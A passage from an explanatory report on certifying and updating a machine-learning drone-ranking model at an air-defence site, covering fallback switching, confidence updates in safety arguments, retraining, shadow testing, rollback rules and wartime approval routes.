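Another option, used in self-driving cars, is to replace an uncertain value with a cautious one. If the estimate of how slippery the road is is uncertain, the car's software can assume the worst and slow down. Fenn and colleagues point out that this works only where a safe worst-case value exists. Ranking has no such value, because raising every uncertain track would fill the top of the list with gulls, and lowering them could hide a drone.

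### Why switching during an attack is dangerous

In the earlier example, the hand-written rule lists 97% of approaching drones in time, while the model lists 99% in most months and 90% among the geese. If the model has got worse, switching to the rule means that seven more drones in 100 are listed in time. If the alarm is false, it means two fewer. Switching therefore improves the average result when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. If the changeover causes the operator to miss one more drone in 100, the chance has to exceed a third.

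Switching between the model and the rule can cause a miss because they list different tracks. Say a drone 100 seconds away is third on the model's list, but on its present course it would pass two kilometres from the site. The rule shows only unidentified tracks that would pass within one kilometre, so the drone disappears from the list as the operator turns the camera towards it. Fenn and colleagues warn that the switching behaviour may itself be a safety property, and that engineers may define it while developing the model, with less rigour than the monitor requires.

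Repeated switching would be worse. If the monitor switches away from the model whenever there are more than 60 tracks, and the number varies between 58 and 63, the list could change every few scans. To prevent this, the site could switch at 61 tracks and return to the model only after the number has stayed below 50 for five minutes. It could also keep each track from the old list on display until the operator has dealt with that track, but this makes the list longer when the operator has the least time.

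An opponent who learned the limit could also force the switch by sending a few cheap decoys to push the count over 60. The opponent would then attack the hand-written rule, whose weaknesses may be easier to guess. Testers should therefore attack the site during the switch, as well as before and after it.

Turning off the ranking would avoid the sudden change but leave the operator with 60 unsorted tracks. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that degraded operation is often preferable in defence because doing nothing can be a failure too. Crews would still need to practise with the fallback.

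### Updating confidence in the safety argument

Monitors can also show whether the claims in a safety case still deserve belief. In Herd and Heinemann's *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), each claim has three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, they are:

- Belief = r / (r + s + 2)
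- Disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 299 flights without a failure, belief in the coastal site's listing claim would be 299/301, or 0.993. Suppose there are then ten more flights, and the model lists one drone late. Adding these results to the earlier ones gives a belief of 308/311, or 0.990. The late listing barely lowers the belief because the 299 earlier successes outweigh it.

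Herd and Heinemann think a safety violation should count for more. Their method adds the new results, then moves a further share of belief to disbelief whenever a batch contains a violation. If that share equals the disbelief from the latest batch, 1/12, belief in the listing claim falls to about 0.91. Ten clean flights would then raise belief by 0.003, and about 2,600 would be needed to bring it back to 0.99.

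So a belief of 0.91 doesn't mean that the model lists 91% of drones in time. The researchers say that their rule departs from ordinary probability to react quickly. The number can help a force decide when to investigate, but an assessor should calculate the failure rate separately.

The demonstration of the method simulated driving past road works, with a detector that looks for traffic cones. In tests before use, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In the simulation, the monitor checked ten camera frames at a time and recorded a violation for any frame in which the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance. When some cones hid others, belief dropped and then recovered slowly. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence.

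The demonstration shows that the numbers change as designed, but not that acting on them would prevent accidents. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, information a real site would not have. The method also treats successive batches as independent, although a wave of geese could affect many consecutive batches.

Herd and Heinemann suggest giving old evidence less weight over time, so that uncertainty rises when no fresh evidence arrives. Griebel and colleagues do this by multiplying belief and disbelief by a fixed factor and adding the remainder to uncertainty. If the coastal site used a factor of 0.98 a week and flew no test drones, uncertainty would rise from almost nothing to 0.2 in 11 weeks. The authority could make the approval lapse at that point. The choice of factor is a judgement, and a gradual rise in uncertainty would still be too slow to account for a new enemy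 drone that arrives overnight.

### One retrained model, from geese to rollback

Suppose staff at the coastal site decide to retrain the model because of the October geese. They fly ten test drones a day through October and November. The developers use 31 days of recordings for training and keep the other 30 for testing.

After retraining the network, the developers begin with a change assessment. The network's weights and training data have changed, while its inputs, the radar and the site's computer have not. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which a change triggers a new review of only the arguments it affects. This could save a lot of work after a change to one conventional program. But retraining can alter every rank, so the developers have to review every claim about the model's behaviour and can reuse only the evidence about the camera, the radar and other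 unchanged parts. Sofia and colleagues also say that every retraining run needs fresh evidence, and they propose demonstrating incremental certification from 2027 to 2029.

The developers then run regression tests by replaying the 299 earlier flights from April to September. The new model lists three drones late, whereas the old one listed none late. With three failures, the test supports a success rate of only about 97%, so the new model has got worse on summer flights while learning from autumn ones. The developers add more summer tracks to the training data and retrain the model. They need to test it on summer flights that played no part in finding or fixing the fault, which is a reason to keep some recordings from every season sealed.

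The corrected model passes, then lists the drone in time on all 300 autumn test flights. Results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, so the flights count as about 158 independent ones and support a success rate of at least 98%. This is below the required 99%, but better than the old model's 90% in autumn and the hand-written rule's 97%.

The site then runs the new model beside the old one for two weeks in "shadow mode", without showing its ranks to the operator. Engineers compare the two lists and use the camera to identify tracks on which they disagree. This can uncover slow computing, missing inputs and a flood of false alerts, but it can't show that the rate of false hostiles is within the site's limit of one in 1,000. Even if all 4,200 tracks were civil aircraft and the model flagged none, the same correlation would reduce them to about 136 independent tracks, enough to support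 only a rate below 2.2%.

Shadow mode also favours the old model if the radar gives extra updates to listed tracks. The old model's list determines which tracks get them, so the new model may have poor data on the tracks it would have ranked higher. Operators do not see the new ranks, so the trial does not test whether they would trust those ranks too much.

The authority must now decide whether 98% is acceptable. It might approve the model for October and November, with four-second scans and no more than 60 tracks, and require another autumn of flights before extending the approval.

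Before the new model goes live, the site should decide what would make it return to the old one. For example, it could switch back after two late listings in ten test flights. A model that lists tracks on time 99% of the time would trigger this rule by chance in only 0.4% of ten-flight sets. A model that had fallen to 80% would trigger it 62% of the time, and one at 90% only 26%, so the rule detects large drops in performance more reliably than small ones. Engineers must also keep the software and settings that the old model needs. If the radar has changed since the old model was approved, switching back would put an untested combination into service.

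### Fast updates in wartime

The autumn update took more than two months, and an opponent can change its drones faster than that. Sofia and colleagues contrast military hardware, which armed forces buy to use for decades, with AI models that may need an update within hours. Their example is a system certified in 2025 that would have to run models trained on data from 2040.

Delaying an update to test it can do more harm than releasing it early. Suppose 20 drones of a new type attack each day and the old model misses 30% of them. During ten days of testing, the old model would miss 60 drones. A retrained model will probably miss 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and misses half. If it were used immediately, it would miss 9.5% on average, or 19 drones over the same ten days.

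That calculation leaves out friendly aircraft. If the hurried model wrongly flags one friendly sortie in 100 and there are 500 sorties a day, it creates 50 false hostiles in the same ten days. The force can check for this quickly because it already has recordings of friendly traffic. Replaying them might take one night, whereas collecting enough flights by the new drone might take weeks. Even an urgent update should therefore pass the friendly-traffic tests before release, but the force can collect evidence about the new threat afterwards.

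A force could approve updates in three ways:

| Route | Suitable change at the coastal site | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reapproval | Connecting the model to weapons or replacing the radar | Reviewers can question the whole safety case | The old model stays in use for weeks or months |
| Advance approval of a bounded set of changes | Retraining the same network on new bird tracks | The force has agreed the tests and limits before it needs them | Small losses and lucky passes accumulate |
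| Temporary acceptance of risk by a commander | Responding to a new enemy drone | The force can act within hours | The commander may not understand the model's faults |

The authority could approve retrained versions in advance by fixing the network design, inputs and permitted sensors, then accepting any version that passes a stated set of tests. Limiting what developers change does not guarantee limits on how the model behaves, so the safety of this approach depends mainly on the tests. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The authority should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data.

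Each version should also be compared with the first approved model. If ten updates each lose 0.3 percentage points against the previous version, each loss looks trivial but the total is three points. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar danger in aviation, where small reductions in safety margins can add up until a system presumed safe is well outside its approved baseline.

A commander can reasonably accept the risk of using a model before full reapproval, because the commander may know that an attack is likely that night and that the old model is failing. But this acceptance adds no evidence about the model, and the crews of friendly and civil aircraft also bear the risk without having had any part in the decision. The acceptance should name the model version, the site and the threat, and expire after a few days unless somebody with independent technical advice renews it. A commander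 who could keep renewing it alone could keep the model in service indefinitely without the evidence required for full reapproval.
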